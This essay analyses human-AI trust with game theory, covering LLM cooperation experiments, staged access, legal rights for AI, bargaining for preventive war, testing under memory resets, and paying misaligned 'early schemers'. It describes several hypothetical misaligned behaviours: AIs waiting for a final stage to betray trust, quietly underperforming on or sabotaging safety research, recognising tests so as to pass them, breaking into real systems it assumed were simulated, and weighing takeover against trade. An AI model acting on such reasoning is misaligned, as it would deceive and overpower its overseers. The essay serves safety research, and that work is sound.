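People seem willing to cooperate with an AI but slow to drop their caution. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 126 people play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money against GPT-5.2. They compared these participants with people who had played one another in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs. Participants knew their partner was an AI and chatted with it, either before every round or only at the start of each game. After each round there was an 80 percent chance of another, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

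| Who played, and when they chatted | Cooperation in games 1–3 | Cooperation in games 5–7 |
|---|---|---|
| Person and AI, at the start only | 79% | 83% |
| Person and AI, before every round | 83% | 82% |
| Two people, at the start only | 60% | 94% |
| Two people, before every round | 74% | 99% |

At first, people paired with the AI cooperated more than people paired with a human. With experience, only those with a human partner rose above the AI group's starting level. When players could chat only at the start, Anwar and Georgalos estimate that about half of those facing the AI came to use a grim trigger, cooperating until the partner defects once and then defecting for the rest of the game. With a human partner, most used the more forgiving tit-for-tat. People also wrote more explicit commitments to the AI and asked it more about its strategy.

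GPT-5.2 had given people little reason for this caution. By the same estimation method, it mostly played tit-for-tat or a grim trigger and never played constant defection. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the plateau at about 82 percent to a lack of trust. Part of it could instead come from people not feeling guilty, since defecting against an AI doesn't take money from anyone.

In staged trust, a grim trigger limits an opportunistic AI to one betrayal, which is enough protection if that betrayal is small. But a faithful AI also makes mistakes, and a human who withdraws all access after the first one will lose the benefits of a long and honest relationship. The experiment had no known last round, so it can't show whether people would become more suspicious as one approached.

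### What points in a prompt can show

A model that wins 5 points in a prompt receives nothing it can use afterwards, so offering more points may not raise the stakes. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, asked ten models to divide sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees with another player. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In the human experiment they copied, people offered a smaller share as the sum grew. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro did so steadily. The other models' offers stayed about the same or went up and down.

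Half of the models did not consistently offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, where the other player cannot reject the offer. These models seem to have followed a norm about fair sharing more than they responded to the other player's options. DeepSeek-R1 responded very sharply to those options, giving almost nothing when the other player could not reject and most often offering a single rupee when they could. Neither result shows what a model would do if it could gain something it had a use for, such as control of a company's accounts.

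Even the recorded choices may be wrong. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) rechecked 1,855 of their own games and withdrew several earlier findings. One model, Kimi K2, had often used its whole text allowance on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software recorded as a defection. These empty answers made up 78 percent of its moves in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so a reader of the original data would have mistaken missing answers for deliberate defection.

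Wording can matter as much as payoffs. In a bluffing game, Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the same incentives in three ways. GPT-4o-mini bluffed on 8 percent of its weak hands under one description and about 65 percent under the other two, while Claude Haiku stayed near 59 percent under all three. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also found that when models did not know how long a 15-round prisoner's dilemma would last, their valid answers stayed 89 to 95 percent cooperative to the end. In Affonso's games, by contrast, cooperation by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 collapsed. This suggests that those two models were reacting to the announced ending rather than just to a long game, though the two experiments used different models.

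Toy games are best at showing what a model can notice and act on. Gemini 3 Pro's fall to zero shows that it recognises a last round and changes its behaviour because of it, an ability that a model waiting for a chance to betray someone would need. The fall is much weaker evidence that the model would betray a real user, because it may be treating points as something to win, like a person bluffing at poker. Cooperation is equally hard to interpret, since a model with large ambitions would lose nothing by being generous with imaginary money.

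### From test games to real systems

Reports of real conduct involve real stakes, but rarely clear payoffs or a known last stage. A report of patient betrayal, as in the four-move example, would show an AI that behaved well while it had little to gain, changed its conduct when a much larger gain came within reach, and used that gain for its own purpose. An AI that pursues its assigned task recklessly may cause the same damage, but it would do so whenever an obstacle stood in its way, early or late.

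OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes conduct closer to recklessness. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI points to the model's persistence, which helps it solve hard problems but also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access. Starting with limited access worked here as its supporters hope, because the model's faults appeared while people could still withdraw that access, though a model patiently waiting for a better opportunity would not have revealed itself so early.

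An AI could also be reckless because it misjudges the stakes. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills and tells it that everything it can reach is simulated, but a configuration mistake has connected it to the internet. The model sees evidence that the systems are real, discounts that evidence, and breaks into a company's network to finish the task.

This model is pursuing the goal that the test gave it. A model waiting for a chance to defect would pay close attention to signs that the systems were real, because they could mean either that it should keep behaving or that its chance had come. The concern with toy payoffs is that behavior in a game may not carry over to real systems, but this model acts on a real system as it would in a game because it believes the stakes are imaginary. A model that is faithful whenever it knows that people could get hurt may still be dangerous if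 it concludes too readily that nobody could.

A model that secretly puts less effort into research it has ethical doubts about would fit neither description. For example, it might complete 60 percent of its coding tasks when it approves of their purpose and 50 percent when it doesn't.

The concealment makes this more troubling than an honest mistake. But the model isn't waiting for anything. It underperforms in the middle of ordinary work and gains no power or resources by doing so. The closest parallel in the earlier models is the bad adviser whose false reports pass for honest errors. Because the model often fails even when it is trying, a single failure is almost no evidence that it underperformed on purpose. Even 100 tasks of each kind might not be enough to tell. A model with a 55 percent chance of success on every task would show a gap of at least ten successes between the two kinds,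 in one direction or the other, about 18 percent of the time by chance.

If a model openly refused a task, the developer would learn of its doubts and could give the work to someone else, but covert underperformance gives the developer no such warning. In safety research, covert underperformance also weakens the evidence people need to judge whether a model deserves more access, and it can do so at every stage, long before the last one.

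## Trade without a known last round, and shifts in power

Backward induction starts from the last move, so it can't start if another round might always follow. A developer and an AI can then have good reason to keep cooperating, even if both are selfish and know it. But this holds only while each side gains more from cooperating than from betrayal, which can change as the AI becomes more powerful.

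### What an unknown end has to mean

Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose that after every round there is the same chance of another. This chance is called the continuation probability. Both players use a grim trigger, so one defection ends cooperation for good. A player who cooperates gets 3 in every round, while a player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in each later round. With d as the weight on the next round, cooperating is at least as good when

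3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d), or d ≥ 1/2.

If the players care about later payoffs as much as present ones, d is the continuation probability, and a 50 percent chance of another round is enough to make cooperation an equilibrium. It is only one possible equilibrium, though, because two players who each expect the other to defect forever will both do so.

Cooperation can unravel even when the players don't know which round will be the last, if they know the latest it could be. Suppose a developer says it will retire a model at some point in the next twelve months. Neither side knows which month, but both know the game can't continue past month 12, so cooperation unravels backward from there.

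The developer could avoid this by retiring the model at random, with a 2 percent chance each month and no final date. The model could then always expect another 50 months of service, however long it had already worked. An opportunistic AI that cares equally about all of those months will honour trust as long as betrayal would gain it less than 50 months of honest work would. The developer would have to retire the model without notice, because notice would create a known last round.

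### Attack or ignore

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose using repeated trade to keep the peace between humans and misaligned AI. They focus on AIs of "moderate power", which have some chance of escaping human control but could also lose a fight. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. If an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent, the owner would gain by replacing it with an AI whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The first AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to strike first.

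| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans could attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, and the AI could attack by doing anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. Both sides would aim for a permanent result, since a surviving opponent could strike back. With these payoffs the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs are possible, including those of an assurance game, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest problem to solve.

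Threatening the AI with punishment won't help, because it already expects to lose everything, but giving it a right not to be deleted might. In one version, the AI gets 1,500 by obeying humans who exploit it within legal limits, compared with 1,000 for fighting them. Humans get 3,500, compared with 3,000 for leaving it alone. This result depends on the exact payoffs. If a one-sided attack brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up 1,000 to make the AI obey, leaving them with 2,999. They would then do better to leave the AI alone, and it would attack them. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep respecting a right that makes them give up so much.

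The two sides also can't sign a contract not to attack each other, because after a breach the victim would have no court left to sue in. Salib and Goldstein instead want to make small, ordinary bargains enforceable. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power, and a court could order either side to pay if it broke the deal. The AI would need the right to make contracts, to own property, so that nobody could confiscate its earnings, and to sue people who harm it. Corporations already have these rights. Salib and Goldstein propose a general legal regime rather than a special deal between a developer and one model.

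### Checking the 1,667 rounds

In the combined game, each side can trade or attack in every round. Trade gives each side a payoff of 3 and leads to another round. A one-sided attack gives the attacker 5,000 and ends the game. Salib and Goldstein calculate that trade becomes the better choice after 1,667 rounds, when it has given each side a total of 5,001.

The result depends on the model's odd assumption that an attacker finishes with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned. An AI that had made 6,000 in 2,000 rounds of trade would therefore lose 1,000 by attacking. If attackers kept their earnings, the same AI would finish with 11,000. Past trade would then not affect the decision, and in every round the AI would gain by attacking unless it expected at least 1,667 more rounds of trade.

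In the three-round example in Salib and Goldstein's appendix, trade brings each side 4 a round and a one-sided attack brings 10, but an attacker loses its earlier earnings. Both sides therefore cooperate to the end, even though they know which round is last, because trading in round 3 brings a player's total to 12, while attacking would leave it at 10. If attackers kept the 8 they had already earned, attacking in round 3 would bring their total to 18. Both sides would then attack in that round, and cooperation would unravel back to round 1. Salib and Goldstein concede in a footnote that cooperation emerges only when the number of rounds is not set in advance. That condition is essential if attackers keep their earnings, which seems more realistic.

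They also leave out discounting, saying that it would generally just increase the number of rounds needed. That is true only if the players are patient enough. Trading forever is worth 3/(1 − d), so it matches the prize for attacking when

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5,000, or d ≥ 0.9994.

If d is 0.9999, trading forever is worth 30,000, and about 1,820 rounds are enough to match the prize. If d is 0.999, trading forever is worth only 3,000, and no number of rounds is enough.

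This condition is easier to meet when the two sides trade more often. With one deal a day, the AI would have to value a payoff a year away at about 80 percent of the same payoff now, after allowing for the chance that it won't be around to collect. With one deal a month, the figure would be 99.3 percent. The numbers in the model are only illustrative, so in practice one would need to estimate how many years of trade a successful attack would be worth.

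Humans need to be just as patient, but they may not be. A company that expects to lose its market next year may care little about trade ten years from now. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company keeps the benefits of shutting down its AI, while the danger of retaliation falls on everyone. So a company might attack even when trade would be better for humanity as a whole.

Even if both sides are patient, mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a player who expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by trading. Let T be the value of trading forever, and suppose that if both sides trade in this round, they will always trade. A player should trade if the chance that the other side will also trade is at least 1,000/(T − 4,000). A chance of 1 in 26 is enough when T is 30,000, but the chance has to be 2 in 3 when T is 5,500. So if trade is worth only slightly more than the prize,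 even a moderate fear of attack can make attacking the better choice.

Salib and Goldstein hope that legal rights would reduce this fear. They favour granting these rights before AIs are strong enough to be a threat, when humans could still take everything those AIs produce. If humans gave up some of that income, it would be evidence that they intend to trade.

### What humans would have to sell

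An AI will keep trading only if people have something it wants. Salib and Goldstein think people could still have something to offer even if AIs became better than them at every task, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, faster than her accountant. But she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays the accountant $300 instead. Likewise, an AI that wanted above all to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, leaving more of its computing power for the search.

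This works only if the AI is short of something that human workers don't use up. An AI short of advanced chips can gain by hiring people, because they don't need those chips to live. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

Comparative advantage also implies only that the AI gains something from trade, and that gain may be smaller than the prize for attacking. If d is 0.9999 and cheap robots reduce the AI's gain from trade from 3 a round to 0.4, trading forever is worth 4,000. The AI still benefits from hiring people, but it would benefit more from attacking them. It might even keep their labour, if it could take control without killing them and make them work on its terms.

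Peaceful trade could also be a bad deal for humans. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models the terms the two sides would settle on. In the model, if the AI has strong bargaining power and no concern for people, humans end up below their baseline payoff even when the AI depends on them completely.

Salib and Goldstein support their proposal with research linking trade to peace. In one randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Such findings are encouraging, but they come from dealings between humans, where neither side could expect to stop needing the other within a few years.

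### When the prize for attacking grows

An AI might become strong enough to attack at almost no risk, and Salib and Goldstein agree that neither trade nor the prospect of losses from fighting would then restrain it. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point, because even a badly beaten humanity could destroy resources the AI wanted. But the incentive to trade can disappear well before an attack becomes free of risk.

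Suppose d is 0.9999, so that trading forever is worth 30,000 to the AI. The prize for attacking starts at 5,000 and doubles every 100 rounds as the AI grows stronger. It passes 30,000 after about 259 rounds, and from then on the AI would gain more by attacking than by trading forever. The AI may wait longer, for the same reason that an opportunist waits when the stakes are rising quickly. But the relationship now has a foreseeable end, even though nobody has set a number of rounds.

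Humans can foresee it too. If they have the same d, 259 rounds of trade are worth only about 770 to them at the start. Attacking immediately would bring them 5,000 if the AI was trading and 1,000 if it attacked at the same time. Both exceed 770, so humans attack in the first round. An AI that expects this also attacks, and each side gets 1,000. Trade would be worth as much to humans as a successful attack only if the AI held off attacking for about 1,820 rounds.

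Slowing the AI's growth doesn't help much here. If the prize doubled every 200 rounds, it would pass 30,000 after about 517 rounds, and the trade until then would be worth about 1,500 to humans. Stopping the growth in time would work much better. If the prize never rose above 20,000, the AI would always prefer to trade, and humans would have no future attack to fear. Because the danger comes from the prize growing faster than the gains from trade, the outcome would also be better if trade became more valuable as the AI became more capable, as Salib and Goldstein expect.

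Salib and Goldstein discuss the temptation to crush a rising rival early, which they call the Thucydides Trap. They regard it as a zero-sum problem that mutually beneficial trade avoids. Yet in this example, trade benefits both sides in every round, and humans still attack because they expect the trade to end. The safeguards they propose for later stages are therefore needed from the beginning. They suggest a ban on AIs improving their own abilities without human oversight, an off switch that works at least some of the time, and a system that could cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which would hurt an AI far more than it would hurt people.

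### Why the side losing power may strike first

Political scientists have studied the same problem between states. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help them, because a dead victim can't retaliate. Similarly, an attacker in Salib and Goldstein's game loses future trade but doesn't have to fear punishment, so the value of that trade has to be enough on its own to deter an attack.

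Fearon argues that a preventive war can begin even when each side understands the other's motives perfectly and both would like to avoid the losses of war. Even if it doesn't fear an attack, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, because the rival can't commit now to making only modest demands later. German leaders were willing to risk war in 1914 partly because they feared the growth of Russian military power.

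Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a shift in power has to be to cause a war. Suppose humans and an AI are dividing a fixed stock of resources, and a war would destroy 20 percent of it and leave the rest to the winner. Humans would win a war today with probability 80 percent, so fighting now is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the resources to them. Next year, the AI's chance of winning will rise from 20 to 50 percent. It could then expect to get 40 percent by fighting, so it would accept no less in a settlement. Humans would get at most 60 percent, so they do better to fight now. If the AI's chance rose only to 40 percent, it would settle for 32 percent, leaving humans with 68 percent, and they would keep the peace.

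For very patient players, the declining side attacks when

Δ(1 − w) > w,

where Δ is the rise in the other side's chance of winning and w is the share of the resources that a war destroys. With w at 20 percent, a rise of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. If a war would destroy half of everything, no rise is large enough. The rise also has to be rapid. When power shifts slowly, the growing side has time to compensate its rival with large concessions while it is still weak.

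Powell finds that an advantage from striking first can have the same effect. If a war would destroy 20 percent of the resources, the threshold is 25 percentage points. When a side's chance of winning is higher by more than that if it attacks than if it is attacked, at least one side would do better by attacking, however the resources are divided. A side that negotiates gives the other side the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the other side. Such an advantage could exist if humans can switch an AI off only before it has copied itself elsewhere.

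The case closest to staged trust is bargaining over something that is itself a source of power. States face this with strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, and a developer faces it when deciding whether to give an AI access to more of its systems. Powell describes another model of Fearon's in which each concession strengthens the side that receives it, which then asks for more. If each concession shifts power only slightly, the two sides never fight, because the weakening side always does at least as well by conceding a little more as by going to war. In the version where war destroys a fixed share of the resources, fighting is certain only if a single concession causes a large jump in power. When that share is 20 percent, the jump must again be at least 25 percentage points.

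Small steps can therefore prevent a war and still leave humans with very little. A large step, such as giving an AI control of the logs that record its own actions, could lead humans to attack the AI instead. A human who shuts down the AI at that point may have no complaint about its conduct so far and no doubt about its present intentions. If humans knew that the AI was faithful, they would have no reason to fear its growing power.

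*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result in a one-round game where humans either trust an AI or attack it pre-emptively. Once the AI would gain by confronting humans who trust it, conflict is the only equilibrium. In practice, humans may not know whether an AI has reached that point. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that such information failures are especially likely between humans and AI, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the systems are hard to interpret. Humans might attack an AI that was never going to become more powerful, or keep trading with one they could no longer defeat.

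Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to limit its own strength, because doing so can prevent an attack on it. An AI that wanted to keep trading could likewise gain by leaving people in control of its electricity supply. This would reassure them only if the AI couldn't remove that control once it was stronger.

### When an AI can't tell whether a stage is real

People can also hide the last stage by making it look like a test. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) study a developer that can run an AI through simulated tasks before deciding whether to deploy it. The developer resets the AI's memory after each task, so the AI doesn't know whether it has done the task before or whether the current task is real. They call this imperfect recall. The AI is either aligned and always does what the developer wants, or misaligned and would rather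 do something harmful.

A misaligned AI then faces a dilemma. The developer has committed to deploying it only if it behaves well in every test, but if it also behaves well in the real task, it wastes its only chance to misbehave. Suppose it gains 9 by misbehaving in the real task, loses 1 by behaving well there, and gets 0 if it is never deployed. Because the AI can't tell the tests from the real task, it has to behave well with the same probability in each. The table shows the best probability for the AI and the results.

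| Number of tests | Chance that it behaves well in any one task | Chance that it passes every test | Chance that it passes and then misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| 5 | 75% | 24% | 6% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% | 2% |
| 50 | 88% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

More tests catch more misaligned AIs, and those that get through behave better in the real task, because they have had to behave well almost all the time to have any chance of deployment. Chen and colleagues call these the screening and disciplining effects. The disciplining effect has a limit, which is 90 percent good behaviour with these payoffs, so it isn't enough on its own when a single betrayal would be catastrophic. But with enough tests, screening can make the chance of deploying a misaligned AI as small as the developer likes.

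The developer could instead let the AI remember everything and randomize the number of tests, much like the lottery over a retirement date. Chen and colleagues find that this can work just as well if the developer can commit to the lottery. But the lottery must sometimes require the developer to deploy an AI that might be misaligned and, if so, would certainly misbehave. A developer free to change its mind would refuse, and the tests would then be useless. Screening by imperfect recall doesn't require this commitment.

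If the AI knows when it is in a test, it can behave well until deployment, and testing is worthless. Chen and colleagues show that if the AI has only partial clues, a developer that commits to its policy can still screen out almost all misaligned AIs by running enough tests. For example, if the AI in the table recognises 40 of 50 tests but can't tell the other 10 from the real task, it loses nothing by behaving well in the 40. Its chance of passing all 50 rises from 0.2 percent to 13 percent, the same as if there had been only 10 tests.

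The stage with the widest access is probably the hardest to imitate. A developer can build a convincing copy of an inbox, but an AI with control of real bank accounts and power stations could check whether its actions had effects in the outside world. If that is the only stage the AI can recognise as real, the earlier tests still show how it behaves when it is unsure, but they give no evidence about how it will behave at that stage. An opportunistic AI would then know it was at move 4 of the running example.

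## Promises, agreements and verification at the last stage

At move 4 of the running example, the AI gets 32 by exploiting its access and 16 by honouring trust, and nothing people do afterwards can change either number. It might still honour trust because it values keeping promises, because the way it makes decisions leads it to, or because people can read its choice before they grant access. People can also make agreements earlier, with AIs that are still too weak to win a fight.

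### Valuing a promise for its own sake

If the AI has promised not to exploit the widest access, and breaking a promise is worse for it than losing 16, it will pass at move 4. If the human knows this, backward induction leads both sides to cooperate from the start.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against relying on an AI's promises. Its example is a deal in which people let an AI grow into a superintelligence, far more capable than any human, in return for a share of the universe's resources. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to break the deal. They argue that it would have no motive to keep its word, and that people could not tell beforehand whether it would.

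They explain human honour as an evolutionary shortcut. A good reputation is useful over a lifetime, and a general distaste for cheating could evolve more easily than honesty limited to situations where reputation was at stake. They doubt that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, will produce the same general distaste. Human honour also tends to weaken once one side no longer needs the other, as when European powers drove Native Americans off land that treaties had reserved for them.

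This is a good reason not to expect honour from intelligence alone, but a weaker reason to rule out honour in systems that learn from human writing and that developers then train to be honest. *A Very Simple Model of AI Dealmaking* assumes that such an AI picks up some of people's reluctance to break agreements and weighs it against what it could gain. Suppose an AI would keep its promise 98 percent of the time if it ignored its payoffs, which is odds of 49 to 1, and each point it could gain by betrayal lowers those odds by a fixed percentage. At move 4, where it could gain 16 points, the AI still keeps its promise 90 percent of the time if each point lowers the odds by 10 percent. That falls to 58 percent of the time at 20 percent a point, and to 14 percent at 30 percent a point. The learned reluctance matters less when an AI pursues its goals harder or stands to gain more.

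A strict rule against breaking promises would hold up better than a reluctance that a large enough prize can outweigh. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training might produce some preference about promises, but that a superintelligence would satisfy it in a strange way that did people no good. That seems right for an AI that tries to maximize promise-keeping, but less so for one that treats its promises as limits on what it may do, because such an AI isn't looking for the best way to satisfy anything.

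The limit would also have to hold as the AI became more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, but doubt that a weaker AI can bind the stronger one it becomes. They cautiously compare this to adults who don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. Some current models cooperated in the last round, but that can't settle the question because they had nothing real to gain by defecting.

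### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a motorist whose car breaks down in the desert at night. A stranger stops, and the motorist promises a large reward for a lift home. The motorist can't lie convincingly and never acts against their own interest. Once home, the motorist would gain nothing by paying, so the stranger can tell that the motorist won't pay and drives on. Philosophers call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker. If the lift is worth $1,000,000 to the motorist and the reward is $1,000, someone who would pay ends up $999,000 better off than someone who wouldn't.

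Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best effects. The motorist should therefore keep the $1,000 after the lift, because paying can't cause something that has already happened. Defenders of the theory agree that people who would pay do better in the desert. They reply that the stranger rewards a disposition, and that a disposition worth having can still lead to an act that isn't worth doing. A motorist who followed the theory would sign an enforceable contract before the lift, or take a pill that guaranteed payment later, because without some such commitment the motorist would stay stranded.

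Yudkowsky and Soares have proposed a rival theory, functional decision theory. An agent following it asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best results, given that other people may have predicted that output. The stranger's choice in the desert depends on what the motorist's procedure would output at home, so under this theory the motorist should pay.

An AI at move 4 is in the same position as the motorist at home. The human has already granted access, so an AI that follows causal decision theory takes the 32. An AI that follows functional decision theory honours trust only if the human's decision depended on a good enough prediction of its choice. It also takes the 32 if people would have granted access to any AI with a clean record.

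How good the prediction must be depends on the payoffs. Suppose the human at move 3 checks what the AI would do at move 4, gets the right answer with probability a, and passes only if the answer is favourable. An AI that would honour trust gets 16 if the check is right and 4 if it is wrong. An AI that would exploit its access gets 32 if the check is wrong and 4 if it is right. Being trustworthy is the better policy when

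16a + 4(1 − a) ≥ 32(1 − a) + 4a, or a ≥ 0.7.

If the widest access were worth 320 to the AI instead of 32, the check would have to be right more than 96 percent of the time. So the more an AI could gain at the last stage, the more accurate people's predictions of its choice must be to give it a reason to be trustworthy.

### Reading the choice in advance

Computer programs can in principle solve the problem, because one program can read another. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of program equilibrium. Two players each submit a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma, and each program reads the other's code before it chooses. One simple program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3, and a player who switched to any other program would get at most 1. Cooperation is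 therefore an equilibrium even though there is no second round. But it is fragile, because one extra space in either program's code would make both defect.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, found a sturdier program that they called FairBot. It cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, rather than getting stuck waiting for a proof about the other, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It implies that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If the statement were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By the theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so both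 cooperate. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, this works even when the two FairBots are written in different programming languages.

Staged trust needs less than this, because the AI moves last. The human has to know what the AI will do, but the AI only has to see that the human has passed. Even so, people can't prove anything useful about what a large AI model will do in the real world. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their position to that of someone offered a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so the buyer should be at least 80 percent sure that it works. Some sellers are honest and some are not, but a clever seller may be honest only with buyers who are mechanics. In the same way, an AI might keep its deals only with people who can tell in advance whether it will.

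They add that an AI's offer to help doesn't solve the problem. If it supplies tools for reading its own intentions, people can't tell whether the tools work. If it helps build safeguards, it may be clever enough to leave a way around them.

This half of the objection is strongest for the deal they have in mind, in which people would have to predict a superintelligence's choices by examining the younger AI that will become it. A developer granting an AI access to a company's accounts has an easier task, because the developer can examine the same version that will get access and then not upgrade it. An imperfect check can also be enough when betrayal is mild, as the 70 percent figure suggests. But when the final betrayal leaves the human with −1000, a human who starts with even odds that the AI is faithful needs a check that is right 95.5 percent of the time.

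AIs may be able to verify one another's intentions long before people can. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two superintelligences supervising the construction of a third that both trust, then handing it power in small steps until it can carry out their agreement. Better verification could therefore help AIs cooperate with one another while leaving people out.

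### Paying an AI that is too weak to win

People have more to bargain with before the last stage. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025) propose paying misaligned AIs that have little chance of taking over. In their example, a misaligned model in 2028 does most of its work properly but quietly sabotages some safety research. It never tries to take over, so nobody discovers its motives. Its successor is also misaligned, but is powerful enough to take over and does so. If people had made a deal with the first model, they might have learned of the danger in time.

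Under the proposal, the developer donates money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, because an AI can't enforce a contract in court. In return, the AI demonstrates its misalignment, stops its sabotage, reports the security flaws it knows about and does not try to take over. The developer trains the AI on documents about the deal so that it will know about it in other conversations. As people confirm parts of its work, the AI can direct some of the money to any harmless purpose. The rest stays in escrow, where neither side can take it, until AI development settles down and people have better tools for judging what the AI did. Somebody has to preserve the old model and the records of its actions because people will need both to make that judgment.

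An early AI might accept a deal with people because its alternatives are poor. Stastny and colleagues consider AIs with no more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future, including through a successor. The developer will soon replace such an AI, and the successor may have quite different goals. The early AI could help the successor take over and hope for a reward, but the two can't agree on terms in advance, whereas people can negotiate with the early AI now. The offer is less attractive to an AI like the one in Bostrom's example, which expects its successor to share its goals.

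Waiting for more certainty can also prevent a deal. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some agreements benefit both sides only while neither knows how the future will turn out. An AI that might be either powerful or helpless in five years has a reason to agree now to share, but it loses that reason if it waits and turns out to be powerful.

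None of this gives an AI at move 4 a reason to pass. An early deal is meant to help people avoid granting the widest access to an opportunistic AI. In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, Lukas Finnveden roughly estimated that if a leading company promised 10 percent of its equity for such payments, the risk of an AI takeover might fall by about 0.14 percentage points. The figure is low partly because Finnveden thought it fairly unlikely that AIs would be misaligned and hiding it, and because people might discover the problem without a deal.

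### How large an offer has to be

Suppose an AI values resources in proportion to their amount. It would take over everything with probability p if it rebelled, and get nothing if it failed. People offer it a share x of everything for cooperating, and it thinks they will pay with probability c. It prefers to cooperate when

cx > p, or x > p/c.

If p is 1 percent and c is 20 percent, people have to offer more than 5 percent of everything. If p is 50 percent, they would have to offer more than 250 percent, so no offer is enough.

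| AI's chance of taking over | Offer needed if it thinks payment is 20% likely | If 50% likely | If 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | More than 5% | More than 2% | More than 1.1% |
| 10% | More than 50% | More than 20% | More than 11% |
| 20% | No offer is enough | More than 40% | More than 22% |
| 50% | No offer is enough | No offer is enough | More than 56% |

Finnveden works through a similar case. Suppose people sincerely offer half of all future resources, and there is a 50 percent chance they will follow through. The AI might halve that chance to 25 percent because it can't fully trust the evidence. The offer is then worth 12.5 percent of everything to the AI, which is enough to deter a rebellion with a 10 percent chance of success. But Finnveden hesitates to recommend giving up so much.

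The formula assumes that people always catch an AI that rebels and fails. If they would catch it only half the time, it could rebel and still have a good chance of being paid, so the offer in the first example would have to rise from 5 to about 10 percent. If judging is poor enough, a more generous or more credible offer gives the AI more reason to rebel. For example, if judges would wrongly fail 40 percent of AIs that cooperated and miss 70 percent of failed rebellions, an AI with a 1 percent chance of taking over would be more likely to be paid if it rebelled (69 percent) than if it cooperated (60 percent). *A Very Simple Model of AI Dealmaking* gives the general condition for this.

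Offers can be far smaller if each extra dollar matters less to the AI than the one before. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to value resources this way. Its example is an AI that assigns a value of 1 − e^(−0.01w) to w dollars. The value rises quickly at first and never exceeds 1, so owning the universe is hardly better for this AI than owning $1,000. If it has a 50 percent chance of taking over and thinks people are 51 percent likely to pay, an offer of about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day spread over time, is enough to make it prefer the deal. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would need an offer of 98 percent of everything.

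Diminishing returns reduce the payment an AI would accept, but it must still trust people to pay. With a 19 percent chance of taking over and a 20 percent chance of payment, the risk-averse AI would cooperate for about $300. If its chance of taking over rises above 20 percent, no sum is enough, because a 20 percent chance of even an unlimited payment would be worth less to it than the attempt. At the last stage, where a takeover is nearly certain to succeed, the chance of payment would have to be even higher.

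Developers would also have to train this attitude into a model whose other goals they had got wrong. Forethought is cautiously optimistic, because almost any strong degree of risk aversion would be enough. If the AI were 10,000 times less risk-averse, the $394 would become $3.94 million, which a company could still afford. But an AI so risk-averse that it cared almost only about its first few dollars would rather steal $10 with 99 percent certainty than wait for a 51 percent chance of $394.

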